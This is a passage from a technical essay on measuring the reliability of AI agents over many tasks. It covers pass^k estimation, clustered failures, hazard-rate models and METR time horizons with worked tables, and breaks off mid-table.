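Most of the calculations so far assume that one task's outcome doesn't change the chances on the next. This assumption can be false in real work, because related tasks often arrive together and a single cause, such as a service outage, can make several tasks in a row fail. The formula θ^n then gives the wrong chance of a failure-free run, even if θ is correct.

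### Mixed runs, uniform runs and repeated tasks

GPT-4o scored 0.909 on yes/no reading questions and 0.552 on multiple-choice ones. Suppose a user's questions are half of each kind, so θ is the average of the two scores, 0.7305, and the user sends ten questions.

In a mixed run, each question is equally likely to be of either kind, and the chance that all ten succeed is 0.7305^10, or 4%. In a uniform run, all ten questions are of the same kind, with either kind equally likely, so the chance is the average of 0.909^10 (38.5%) and 0.552^10 (0.3%), or 19%. The model's long-run accuracy is 73% in both cases. A user who knows which kind is coming should use the figure for that kind, 38.5% or 0.3%, instead of the average.

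The user might also pick one question at random and ask it ten times, each time in a fresh session. The two scores aren't enough to calculate the chance of ten successes, because it depends on how much questions of the same kind differ in difficulty. The chance would be 19%, as in the uniform run, if all questions of one kind were equally hard, and 73% if the model got each question either always right or always wrong.

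For a given θ, then, a failure-free run becomes more likely as its tasks have more in common, because the failures are concentrated in fewer runs. Fixing the number of questions of each kind makes a failure-free run less likely. A run with exactly five questions of each kind succeeds 3.2% of the time, slightly less than the mixed run's 4.3%, because it can never contain mostly easy questions.

The formula θ^n describes only the mixed run. Processing invoices one supplier at a time is closer to the uniform run, and resetting passwords all day is close to repeating one task.

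### Measuring repeated success with pass^k

Researchers measure reliability on repeated tasks with pass^k, the probability that k attempts at the same task all succeed. Yao and colleagues introduced it in 2024 with τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service conversations. Gupta (2025), in *ReliabilityBench*, cites the τ-bench finding that agents with a 60% success rate on single attempts could achieve only 25% consistency over several.

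Let ρ (rho) be an agent's chance of success on one particular task. If the attempts are independent, pass^k for that task is ρ^k, and pass^k for a benchmark is the average of ρ^k over its tasks. The averaging has to come last, because raising the benchmark's average success rate to the power k would instead give the chance of succeeding on k different tasks in a row.

Nobody knows ρ, so the tester makes t attempts, counts c successes and computes

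C(c, k) / C(t, k),

where C(t, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of t. The result is the share of all groups of k attempts that contain only successes. With three successes in four attempts, three of the six possible pairs are clean, so pass^2 is 50%.

This estimate is correct on average but can be very noisy for a single task. *AgentWorld* (Agarwal, Das and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 8 of 10 attempts. Only one of the 45 possible groups of eight attempts contains no failures, so the estimate of pass^8 is 2.2%. The paper treats this as the agent's actual chance of eight successes in a row, but if ρ is 0.8, that chance is 0.8^8, or 17%.

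The table shows what the estimator would return if ρ really were 0.8.

| Successes in 10 attempts | How often this happens | Estimated pass^8 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 or fewer | 32% | 0% |
| 8 | 30% | 2.2% |
| 9 | 27% | 20% |
| 10 | 11% | 100% |

The estimates average 17%, as they should, but their standard deviation is 30 percentage points, so no single estimate is a good guide. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) gives an exact formula for this spread. The estimator is much more useful for a benchmark of several hundred tasks, where errors in the estimates for individual tasks largely cancel out.

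The obvious alternative is (c/t)^k. It gives a more sensible 17% for 8 successes in 10, but it is too high on average (29% in the same example) because lucky results raise the estimate more than unlucky ones lower it. Adding tasks doesn't remove this error, since it has the same direction on every task.

Milletarì and Kundu also warn against treating repeated attempts as extra tasks. They simulated 20 attempts at each of 20 tasks, with chances of success spread evenly between 0 and 1. Counting the 400 attempts as independent tasks gave a standard error of 2.5 percentage points for the average success rate, while the correct figure was 7.3.

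### How consistent current agents are

pass^k can be much higher than θ^k, as METR's tests of a GPT-5 agent show. Among tasks near its time horizon, the agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeds half the time on the mixed tasks, θ is 0.5. It would then complete eight different randomly chosen tasks without a failure 0.4% of the time, but would succeed on all eight attempts at one randomly chosen task 33% of the time.

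METR runs each task only six times, so an agent that "always" succeeds on a task in this data may still fail it sometimes. An agent with a 90% chance of success on a task would succeed in all six runs 53% of the time. If the true chance of success on the "always" tasks were 95%, pass^8 would be 22% instead of 33%.

More recent tests show the same pattern. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 507 business tasks, such as refunds, booking changes and insurance claims, with 20 attempts at each. Every attempt began with a reset database, and a program checked the final records for wrong, missing or extra changes. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) used OSWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate desktop software. The last column of the table is the single-attempt success rate raised to the power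 k, which gives the chance of succeeding at all k tasks when they are different tasks drawn from the same benchmark.

| Agent | Test | k | One attempt | Same task k times | k different tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Business | 20 | 66.5% | 47.5% | 0.03% |
| Kimi-K3 | Business | 20 | 57.4% | 17.6% | 0.001% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Business | 20 | 51.7% | 10.9% | 0.0002% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Desktop | 3 | 70.2% | 61.2% | 34.6% |
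| GPT-5 | Desktop | 3 | 57.6% | 45.4% | 19.1% |
| Kimi 2.5 | Desktop | 3 | 50.8% | 35.7% | 13.1% |

Reading Claude Opus 5's pass^20 as its chance of completing 20 different tasks overstates that chance by a factor of more than 1,600. The figure means that on nearly half of the tasks, the agent is almost certain to succeed each time, which helps only users whose work consists of those tasks.

The business figures in the fifth column are probably a little high, because Li and colleagues estimated them with (c/t)^k. With 20 attempts and k = 20, the unbiased estimate is the share of tasks that succeeded every time. Their method gives GPT-5.2 a pass^20 of 11.75%, but the model succeeded all 20 times on only 44 tasks, or 8.7%.

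In a longer desktop test with GPT-5, the agent solved about 78% of tasks at least once in ten attempts and about 36% in all ten. So it never solved about 22%, and its results varied on the other 42% or so. Some failures are very persistent. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of multi-stage analytical work, 11 of 13 agents had a pass^3 of zero on one category of task, and the best agent reached only 0.111.

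Removing the randomness from a model's output doesn't make the model consistent. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues set the temperature to zero for three small models and fixed the way the hardware batches calculations. Pass^3, the share of tasks solved in all three attempts, rose for two of the models and fell for the third, and it stayed below the single-attempt success rate for all three. Clearer instructions helped more, raising pass^3 from 45% to 58% for GPT-5 and from 61% to 67% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. But the researchers could see the scoring program when they wrote those instructions, so part of the gain may come from telling the agent what the program checks.

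### When one failure makes the next more likely

Tasks can also affect each other through their order. A simple way to describe this is a model that the statistician Klotz published in 1973, in which the chance of success depends only on the previous outcome. Let λ (lambda) be the chance of success right after a success. The first task succeeds with probability θ and each later one with probability λ, so

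R(n) = θλ^(n−1).

With independent tasks, λ equals θ and the formula reduces to θ^n.

It is often easier to think about f, the chance that a failure follows a failure. (Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, use λ for this quantity.) In the long run, switches from success to failure must be as common as switches back, so θ(1−λ) = (1−θ)(1−f). Solving for λ gives

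λ = 1 − (1−f)(1−θ)/θ.

The table keeps θ at 0.99 and changes only f.

| f | Average failures in a cluster | R(100) | Chance of passing 500 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 1.01 | 37% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 2 | 60% | 8% |
| 90% | 10 | 90% | 60% |

All three models fail on 1% of tasks. When failures come in clusters of ten, there are a tenth as many clusters as there would be separate failures, so most runs of 100 tasks avoid them. This helps a user who needs a clean run, but it makes θ harder to learn from a test. A model with θ = 0.99 would almost never pass 500 tests in a row if its failures were independent, but would do so more than half the time if they came in clusters of ten.

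The two effects cancel only if the clustering in the test also occurs in use. A failure-free test on 500 invoices from one supplier is weak evidence about the next 100 if those come from many suppliers.

Negative correlation, where a failure makes the next task more likely to succeed, hardly matters for a reliable model. With θ = 0.99 and f = 0, R(100) is 36.2%, compared with 36.6% under independence.

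Salako and Zhao point out that Klotz's model can't represent software updates that add or remove faults, or failures that are more common at certain times. Users of language models should expect both, since a provider may update a model during a long run or slow down at busy hours.

### How a little doubt changes a clean test

Few assessors can be sure that their tests are independent. Salako and Zhao considered an assessor who has some doubt. This assessor wants to show that a system fails on no more than 1 demand in 10,000, the target for a backup protection system at the Sizewell B nuclear power station. The assessor is 90% sure that the tests are independent, and gives a probability of 5% each to positive and negative correlation. Salako and Zhao looked for the lowest confidence in the target that these beliefs allow after a series of tests without failures.

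At first, this worst-case confidence stays close to the ordinary figure. As failure-free tests accumulate, the ordinary figure rises towards certainty, but the worst-case figure peaks and then falls towards zero. Any doubt about positive correlation, however small, eventually has this effect, while doubt about negative correlation makes no visible difference.

More successes can lower confidence, as in this simplified example. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 65% chance that a system meets the target, failing independently on 1 task in 20,000, and a 30% chance that it fails independently on 1 in 1,000. The remaining 5% is the chance that it is a system with a 1 in 1,000 probability of failing every task and that otherwise passes them all.

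| Clean tests | Confidence that the system meets the target |
|---|---|
| 0 | 65% |
| 1,000 | 79% |
| 5,000 | 91% |
| 10,000 | 89% |
| 100,000 | 8% |

A few thousand tests without a failure rule out the system that fails independently on 1 task in 1,000. With more failure-free tests, the good system also becomes doubtful, since it would pass 100,000 tests in a row only 0.7% of the time. The perfectly correlated system would do so 99.9% of the time, so it becomes the better explanation.

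Taken literally, this result is less alarming than it looks, because a system that always repeats its last outcome will never fail once it has passed a task. The danger is a run of successes that ends when testing does. Salako and Zhao suggest this could happen because the tests are easier than real use or because the scorer misses failures. In either case, a longer failure-free test adds nothing, and the assessor would do better to check the test itself.

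Their theorem also concerns a limit on the failure probability, not R(n), and they leave to later work the question of whether other measures are more robust. For tests of a few hundred tasks, the ordinary calculation is a fair guide early on but becomes less trustworthy as the claim gets stronger.

### HIP-LLM's memory test

The method HIP-LLM assumes that tasks are independent, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues tried to find out how much a shared conversation would matter. They asked 300 BoolQ questions in a single session and sent the whole history with each one. The history grew to about 201 kilobytes by the end, and they used its size as a stand-in for how strongly the answers depended on each other. They then recalculated their results with θ for BoolQ set to 0.915 for independent answers and to 0.940 and 0.945 for dependent ones.

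The envelopes shifted smoothly towards higher reliability, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues concluded that their results were stable. But raising θ represents a more accurate model without making its answers depend on each other. The calculation still multiplied θ by itself for each future task and counted every answer as separate evidence. The test therefore shows how a change in accuracy on one benchmark affects the total, but it doesn't check whether tasks fail independently.

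Dependence between tasks can change R(10) a lot even when θ stays the same. If θ is 0.915 and answers are independent, R(10) is 41%. Raising θ to 0.945 increases it to 57%. If θ stays at 0.915 but half of all failures are immediately followed by another failure, R(10) is 60%.

Counting how often one failure directly followed another in the session could have shown whether the questions failed independently. At θ = 0.915, 300 questions produce about 25 failures. If these were independent, one failure would directly follow another about twice. If half of all failures led to another, it would happen about 12 times. The researchers report how the conversation grew, but not this count. Until somebody publishes it, using fresh sessions remains the safest course.

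### Checks an assessor can run

Counting neighbouring failures is the easiest check, because it needs only the test results in the order the tasks ran. If tasks fail independently, r failures in N tasks should include about r(r−1)/N cases where one failure directly follows another. For 20 failures in 1,000 tasks, that is 0.38. Even four such cases would be strong evidence of clustering, because chance would produce that many less than once in 1,000 tests. For smaller tests, a computer can shuffle the results several thousand times and count how often the shuffled list has at least as many neighbouring failures as the real one.

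Rerunning the tasks in a shuffled order helps to show why failures cluster. If the clusters break up and the same tasks fail in their new positions, related tasks were probably next to each other in the original order. If different tasks fail but the clusters remain, the cause is more likely to be an outage, a change at the provider or a shared conversation. Logging technical failures separately also helps. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes a check that runs each task five times and discards runs that failed for reasons such as exhausted credit or a crashed test environment. Discarding them is right for judging the agent, but a user who needs 100 payments made overnight should count those failures too.

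To check whether a shared session changes accuracy, an assessor can run the same tasks in a shared session and in fresh ones, then apply McNemar's test, which uses only the tasks whose result changed. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues used it to compare how many tasks an agent solved every time under different settings. If b tasks fail only in the shared session and c fail only in fresh ones, the statistic is (b−c)²/(b+c), and a value above 3.84 would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. For example, if b is 18 and c is 6, the statistic is 6. The test can detect a change in θ but not clustering, so it doesn't replace the count of neighbouring failures.

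Running each task several times shows whether failures are concentrated in particular tasks. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends extra runs where results vary or mistakes are costly, and listing recurring failures in test reports. Users can then avoid giving the model those tasks. A short series of successes is weaker evidence, because an agent that succeeds five times out of five could still have only a 55% chance of success on that task, at 95% confidence.

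If the work arrives in batches, the most direct check is to test whole batches and count the clean ones, those with no failures. Suppose 1,000 tasks in 50 realistic batches of 20 produce 20 failures. If tasks failed independently, about 33 batches would be clean, since 0.98^20 is about 67%. If 45 are clean, the user's chance of a clean batch is about 90%, and θ^n is the wrong formula for this work. This check takes many tasks, though, and even 50 batches leave a standard error of about 4 percentage points on that 90%.

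Checks that count failures can't be used when a test has none. The assessor then has to rely on the test's design, in which tasks come from many sources and each runs in a fresh session. Planting some wrong answers among the results also shows whether the scorer would have caught a failure.

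## Workflows in which each step depends on the last

An agent that closes a company's monthly accounts might match payments to invoices, correct the ledger and then write a report from it. Later steps use files the agent has already changed, so a wrong entry in the ledger carries over into the report. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues exclude such workflows from HIP-LLM because its curve assumes that earlier tasks don't affect later ones.

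Raising the success rate for one step to the power of the number of steps can overestimate or underestimate the workflow's chance of success. A growing history may make later steps harder than they were when tested separately. But an agent may also notice and repair an early mistake, so that the workflow succeeds even though a step failed.

The simplest solution is to treat the whole workflow as one task and measure its θ. A company that closes 12 sets of accounts, each in a fresh session, can then use θ^12 as before. This works only for workflows as long as the ones in the test. To predict θ for a longer workflow, the company needs some idea of how the risk of failure changes as the work goes on.

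### The hazard rate

The hazard rate is the chance of failing at the next step, given no failure so far. If the hazards at successive steps are h₁, h₂ and so on, the chance of completing n steps without a failure is

S(n) = (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)…(1 − hₙ).

This formula holds even when the steps affect each other, because each hazard is the chance of failing at that step given that all the earlier steps succeeded. An agent whose hazard stays at 1% has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps. The chance is 13% for an agent whose hazard rises steadily from 1% to 3% over those steps, and 61% for one whose hazard falls steadily from 1% to zero. A test of single steps in fresh sessions measures only h₁, which is 1% for all three agents, so it can't distinguish them.

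### When one mistake leads to others

In experiments by Sinha and colleagues, models had the plan and all the knowledge the task required and only had to carry out simple steps, but their accuracy fell as steps accumulated. One reason was the length of the history. Another, according to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), was that earlier errors raised the error rate on later steps in models that answer without reasoning first. Qwen3 in its "thinking" mode, which does reason first, was still fairly stable at turn 100.

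The damage from this effect depends on whether the work can tolerate any mistakes. Suppose an agent gets 1% of steps wrong while its history contains no mistakes, and 10% once it contains one. The table compares this agent with one that always gets 1% wrong, over 100 steps.

| | Always 1% | 10% after a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of mistakes | 1.0 | 4.3 |
| Chance of no mistakes | 37% | 37% |
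| Chance of at most two mistakes | 92% | 45% |

The second agent's extra mistakes occur only in runs that have already failed, so it is no worse for a user who needs all 100 steps to be right, but it is much worse for a user who can correct one or two mistakes by hand.

To predict clean runs, the assessor should measure step accuracy using only the steps up to and including the first mistake in each run. The second agent gets 95.7% of all its steps right on average, which would imply that about 1% of its 100-step runs are clean (0.957^100), but 37% are.

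Khanal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond pass@1* that correlated errors make reliability decline faster than it would if the steps were independent. They ran ten models on 396 tasks of different lengths, for a total of 23,392 attempts. The score for software tasks fell from 0.90 to 0.44 as the tasks got longer, while the score for document processing hardly changed. The models' ranking also changed with task length.

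Correlated errors can make an average score fall faster, as the 4.3 mistakes in the table show, but they don't by themselves make clean runs rarer. If we hold the accuracy before the first mistake fixed, as in the table, the chance of a clean run stays the same. If we hold the average accuracy fixed instead, clean runs become more common, as they do whenever failures cluster. Clean runs become rarer than independence predicts only if the chance of a mistake at the next step rises in runs that have had none yet, perhaps because the history is getting long or the later steps are harder.

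The contrast between software and documents is the more useful result for choosing a model. An agent may handle long documents about as well as short ones but still fail at long programming jobs, so a rate of decline measured on one kind of work doesn't apply to another.

### A constant hazard and a half-life

The largest public collection of results on tasks of different lengths comes from METR. It measures a task's length by how long a human expert takes to complete it, though an agent usually finishes several times faster. METR records only whether each attempt succeeded at the end, but we can still ask what kind of hazard would produce its results.

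Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed the simplest answer, a constant hazard for every minute that a human would need. The success rate then falls exponentially with task length, like the number of atoms left in a radioactive sample, and the 50% horizon is the agent's half-life. If T₅₀ is the 50% horizon, the chance of success on a task of length t is

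S(t) = 0.5^(t/T₅₀).

A task twice as long has the square of the success rate. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing Monday's and Tuesday's, and a task four times as long as the 50% horizon succeeds only 6% of the time. To find the horizon for another success probability p, set S(t) equal to p and take logarithms:

T_p = T₅₀ × ln p / ln 0.5.

For p = 0.99, this gives a horizon about 1/69 as long as the 50% horizon, so an agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would be 99% reliable only on tasks of up to 52 seconds.

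We would expect a constant hazard if a task were a chain of small subtasks and failing any one of them meant failing the whole task. The subtasks can differ in length. The predicted chance of success on a 60-minute task is the same whether we divide it into six 10-minute subtasks or into a 20-minute subtask followed by forty 1-minute ones.

Ord tested the idea on METR's first set of results, which covered 170 tasks. The best agent at the time, based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. A constant hazard predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data. The exponential curve fitted the results for six agents about as well as METR's own curve did, with one parameter instead of two. Ord took this as indirect evidence that agents of that generation were not very good at recovering from their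 mistakes.

Human results did not fit a constant hazard as well. People succeeded on about half of the tasks that took 1.5 hours, so a constant hazard predicts about 0.4% success at 12 hours, but they still succeeded more than 20% of the time. Perhaps people are better at catching their own mistakes. Ord also pointed out that METR's graph combined people of different abilities, which would keep the success rate higher on long tasks even if each person had a constant hazard.

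### A falling hazard

In January 2026 Gus Hamilton fitted METR's data with the Weibull distribution, which engineers often use for parts that wear out or that tend to fail early. Its formula is

S(t) = exp(−(λt)^κ).

Here λ (lambda) sets the overall failure rate and κ (kappa) determines how the hazard changes over time. The hazard at time t is κλ^κ × t^(κ−1). It is constant if κ = 1, rises with time if κ > 1 and falls if κ < 1. With κ = 0.6, the hazard drops by about 24% each time t doubles.

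Hamilton's estimates of κ were significantly below 1 for every model. This persuaded Ord, who wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) that AI agents probably don't have a constant hazard after all. A better fit alone would not have convinced him, because a curve with an extra parameter will always fit at least as well. He put the typical κ at about 0.6 for agents and about 0.37 for humans. Newer models had a lower λ than older ones but much the same κ.

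To find a horizon under the Weibull curve, raise the earlier ratio to the power 1/κ:

T_p = T₅₀ × (ln p / ln 0.5)^(1/κ).

With κ = 0.6, the 99% horizon is about 1/1,160 of the 50% horizon, compared with 1/69 under a constant hazard, and the success rate at four times the 50% horizon is 20%, compared with 6%. A falling hazard puts more of the risk at the start, so for a given 50% horizon it lowers the success rate on tasks shorter than that horizon and raises it on longer ones.

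METR uses yet another curve, the log-logistic:

S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/T₅₀)^β).

The exponent β (beta) sets how steeply success falls. A β of 1 puts the 80% horizon at a quarter of the 50% horizon, which matches Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The table applies all three curves to a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. The Weibull row uses Ord's typical κ of 0.6, not a value fitted to this model.

| Curve | 80% horizon | 90% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on a 4-hour task |
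|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 19 min | 9 min | 51 s | 6% |
| Log-logistic, β = 1 | 15 min | 7 min | 36 s | 20% |
| Weibull, κ = 0.6 | 9 min | 3 min | 3 s | 20% |

The log-logistic and Weibull curves fit METR's data about equally well, with the log-logistic slightly ahead. They are close where most of the data lie but diverge at the ends. In the table, the Weibull 99% horizon is a twelfth of the log-logistic one, and Ord reports a twentieth for the fitted curves. He slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before considering the data, but concludes that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain".

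The value of κ matters as much as the choice of curve. Hamilton's estimates for the leading models ranged from 0.6 to 0.9. At 0.9, the 99% horizon would be about 1/110 of the 50% horizon, a fraction about ten times as large as at 0.6.

### How easy and hard tasks can mimic a falling hazard

The hazard can fall across a set of tasks without falling within any of them. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a constant 1% chance of failure in every ten minutes of work, and half are hard, with a constant 20% chance. The last column of the table gives the hazard inferred from the average alone.

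| Task length | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | Average | Apparent hazard over the last ten minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 99% | 80% | 90% | 10.5% |
| 1 hour | 94% | 26% | 60% | 5.9% |
| 2 hours | 89% | 7% | 48% | 2.7% |
| 4 hours | 79% | 0.5% | 40% | 1.1% |

The apparent hazard falls by a factor of nine, even though no run becomes safer. The hard tasks fail early, and easy tasks account for nearly all the successes at long durations, including 93% by the two-hour row.

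Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Ruiqi Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that any log-logistic curve with β of 1 or less, and any Weibull curve with κ of 1 or less, could come entirely from tasks with constant hazards that differ from one task to the next. METR's curves meet this condition when the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon. GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes, less than a fifth of its 50% horizon, according to METR figures that tdo (2025) posted in *tdko's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong.

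The same curve could arise even if the hazard rose during each task, provided the tasks differed enough in difficulty. So Hamilton's estimates, however precise, don't show that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it works.

The explanation matters when a user is deciding whether to interrupt a run. Suppose an agent has been working for two hours without a mistake. The next ten minutes are probably safer than the first ten seemed at the start, whether the agent's hazard has fallen or the job was easy all along. But restarting in a fresh session would bring back the high initial hazard if the agent became safer by settling into the job, whereas it would add no risk if the job is simply easy.

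Differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length also affect what a horizon means. In a model by Moss that Ruiqi Zhao describes, the 80% horizon changes by about a factor of ten depending on whether it refers to a typical task of a given length or to the average over all tasks of that length. Somebody who always gives an agent the same routine job may therefore see a very different success rate from the one METR's curve implies.

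### What repeated runs can reveal

Running the same task several times helps to separate difficulty from hazard, because the difficulty is the same each time. In Ruiqi Zhao's model, a task has a difficulty Z that multiplies its hazard, and one run succeeds with probability

exp(−Z(t/s)^k),

where s sets the time scale and k plays the role of κ, but within a single task. If the runs are independent, the chance that four of them all succeed is exp(−4Z(t/s)^k). That is the same as the chance of one success on an equally difficult task 4^(1/k) times as long.

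If the hazard is constant, k is 1, and four runs of a task are as risky as one run of a task four times as long. The 50% horizon for four successes out of four should then be a quarter of the ordinary one, and shorter still if the hazard falls during a run. But an analysis of METR's data by Merlet Echavarría, which Ruiqi Zhao cites, found that the ordinary horizon was only about 2.3 to 2.4 times as long. That implies a k of about 1.6, which means the hazard rises during the task. An anonymous paper under review also found values of k above 1 after correcting for difficulty.

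So the same data seem to show a falling hazard in single runs and a rising one in repeated runs. The second reading at least allows for differences in difficulty, but it assumes that the first hour of a four-hour task is no harder than a one-hour task. If long tasks are harder from their first minute, the estimate of k will be too high. We can't test this with METR's data, because each task has only one length and METR scores it only at the end.

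Ruiqi Zhao therefore ran four experiments on generated tasks in which a program could check every step. Two open-weight reasoning models attempted each problem in a short version and in one with twice as many steps, and Zhao compared their accuracy only on the first steps, which both versions shared. In all four experiments, accuracy on those steps was lower in the longer version.

The longer prompts included longer lookup lists, which accounted for the largest part of the drop in both models. With the lists held fixed, asking for more steps had little effect on one model but still affected the other. The experiments used artificial tasks, so they don't prove that METR's long tasks are harder from the start, but they do show that reading METR's curve as a hazard within each task relies on an assumption that can fail.

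An assessor can use this design to test a real workflow. For the monthly accounts, the assessor could give the agent one job with 50 payments and another with the same 50 followed by 50 more, then compare its accuracy on the first 50. If accuracy is lower in the longer job, the company should consider splitting the work into smaller batches. The assessor could also score the ledger before the agent starts on the report to see where the failures begin, which a single score at the end can't show.

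### Time horizons in 2026

Horizons have grown so quickly that METR has struggled to measure them. In January 2026, the longest 50% horizon on METR's tasks was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5 (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explained that there were few very long tasks and that the times humans take on them were more often guessed than measured. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

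On November 20, 2026, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of tasks that models can complete has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months, and METR has added much longer tasks to its tests. The models still fell short of people on open-ended work that calls for judgement.

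An 80% horizon is closer to what most users need, but METR reads it off the same two-parameter curve as the 50% horizon. If a new model does better on very long tasks, the fitted curve becomes flatter, which can lower the 80% horizon even if the model does just as well on short tasks as earlier models did. METR (2026) also noted in March that its results were becoming more sensitive to choices in the analysis. Correcting one modelling mistake had reduced the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

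In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (October 2026), the Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They used the data to estimate how difficulty rises with the time a task takes a human, rather than assuming that it rises in a straight line with the logarithm of that time. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, and followed almost a straight line elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their curves also predicted results held back from the fitting better than METR's method did.

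None of the three simple curves has such a flat stretch. With a constant hazard, an agent that succeeds on 98% of 2-minute tasks should succeed on only 74% of 30-minute ones, since 0.98^15 is 0.74. Nguyen and Fithian's results suggest a much smaller drop, possibly in part because the time a task takes a person is a rough guide to how hard it is for an AI, especially when the task is short.

The human times are also uncertain. About four people attempted a typical task, and METR averaged the times of those who succeeded, but for 29% of tasks it used an expert's estimate instead. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated how this uncertainty affects the horizons. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves were much less certain, because a systematic error in the human times as large as the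 usual difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

Real work may be harder than METR's tasks, which are self-contained and have clear rules for success. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR-style horizons with data that OpenAI and Google have released on their internal work. At 80% success, the METR-style horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam inferred the METR-style horizons from the models' scores on another index, so some of the gap may come from that conversion, but the gap is large enough that a company should not expect METR's horizons to hold for its own projects.

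### Why there is no 99% horizon

METR has other reasons for not publishing one besides the number of tasks it would need. Very short tasks are hard to design, reliable human times for them are hard to get, and the result would depend heavily on the method of analysis.

The 99% horizon would be sensitive to small changes in the 50% and 80% horizons, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet shows. The model's original horizons were 59 and 15 minutes, from which METR's type of curve gives a 99% horizon of 36 seconds. *The Ineliminable Anchor* cites METR figures from March 2026 of about 55 and 20 minutes, which raise the 99% horizon to nearly two minutes.

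The range of possible 99% horizons is wider for the newest models. If a working week means a 50% horizon of 40 hours, the 99% horizon would be 35 minutes with a constant hazard and 2 minutes with a Weibull curve and κ = 0.6. Nguyen and Fithian found that task length is a poor guide to difficulty in almost exactly this range.

METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a trend similar to those at 50% and 80%. If so, the curve also determines how long users must wait for higher reliability at a given task length. Assuming a constant hazard and a doubling time of seven months, Ord estimated in 2025 that the 99% horizon would reach any given length about four years after the 50% horizon did. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the wait would be 22 months under a constant hazard and about three years under the Weibull curve.

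The differences between the curves grow when a user needs many tasks to succeed in a row. Suppose that paying an invoice takes a person five minutes and the agent has a 50% horizon of 40 hours. The log-logistic curve with β = 1 gives a θ of 99.8% and an 81% chance of paying 100 invoices correctly. The Weibull curve with κ = 0.6 gives a θ of 98.3% and an 18% chance. We can't determine from METR's data which curve to trust for such short tasks, so the user would learn far more from a few hundred test invoices than from the agent's time horizon.

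## When the ranking of models depends on the length of the run

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues suggest choosing a model by its reliability curve. They recommend a model with a higher but more steeply falling curve for a few critical diagnostic questions in healthcare, and suggest that one with a lower but flatter curve may be better for a long series of legal documents. This advice only makes sense if the two curves cross, so that the model that is worse on one task is better over many. Under HIP-LLM's own assumptions, the curves can't cross once θ is known.

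### Why curves with a known θ never cross

Suppose that tasks are independent and that model A has a higher success probability than model B, so θ_A > θ_B > 0. Multiplying each side by itself n times preserves the inequality, so

θ_A^n > θ_B^n for every n.

The model that is more likely to succeed at one task is therefore also more likely to complete a thousand without a failure. The ratio of model A's chance to model B's is (θ_A/θ_B)^n, which grows with n because θ_A is greater than θ_B.

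| n | θ = 0.99 | θ = 0.98 | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 98% | 1 point | 1.01 |
| 10 | 90.4% | 81.7% | 8.7 points | 1.11 |
| 69 | 50.0% | 24.8% | 25.2 points | 2.01 |
| 300 | 4.9% | 0.2% | 4.7 points | 21 |

Each additional task reduces the better model's remaining chance of a failure-free run by 1% and the worse model's by 2%. A graph of these curves can still seem to show a trade-off, because the better model's curve is steeper beyond 69 tasks. At 100 tasks, for example, one more task lowers the better model's chance by 0.37 percentage points and the worse model's by only 0.27, because the worse model's chance is already much lower.

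The four models in HIP-LLM's experiment kept the same order at every n, so the experiment gives no example of the trade-off either. One version of the advice can still be justified on price, because a legal team that can tolerate an occasional failure might accept a less reliable model if it is cheaper. But that reason would apply to short runs too.

### How ignorance alone can make curves cross

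Predictive reliability averages over the possible values of θ, so the proof doesn't cover it. Suppose model A has failed 10 of its 1,000 tests and model B has passed all 20 of its tests. With a uniform prior, B's predictive reliability is 21/(21 + n).

| n | A, predictive | B, predictive | A, 95% lower bound | B, 95% lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.24 |
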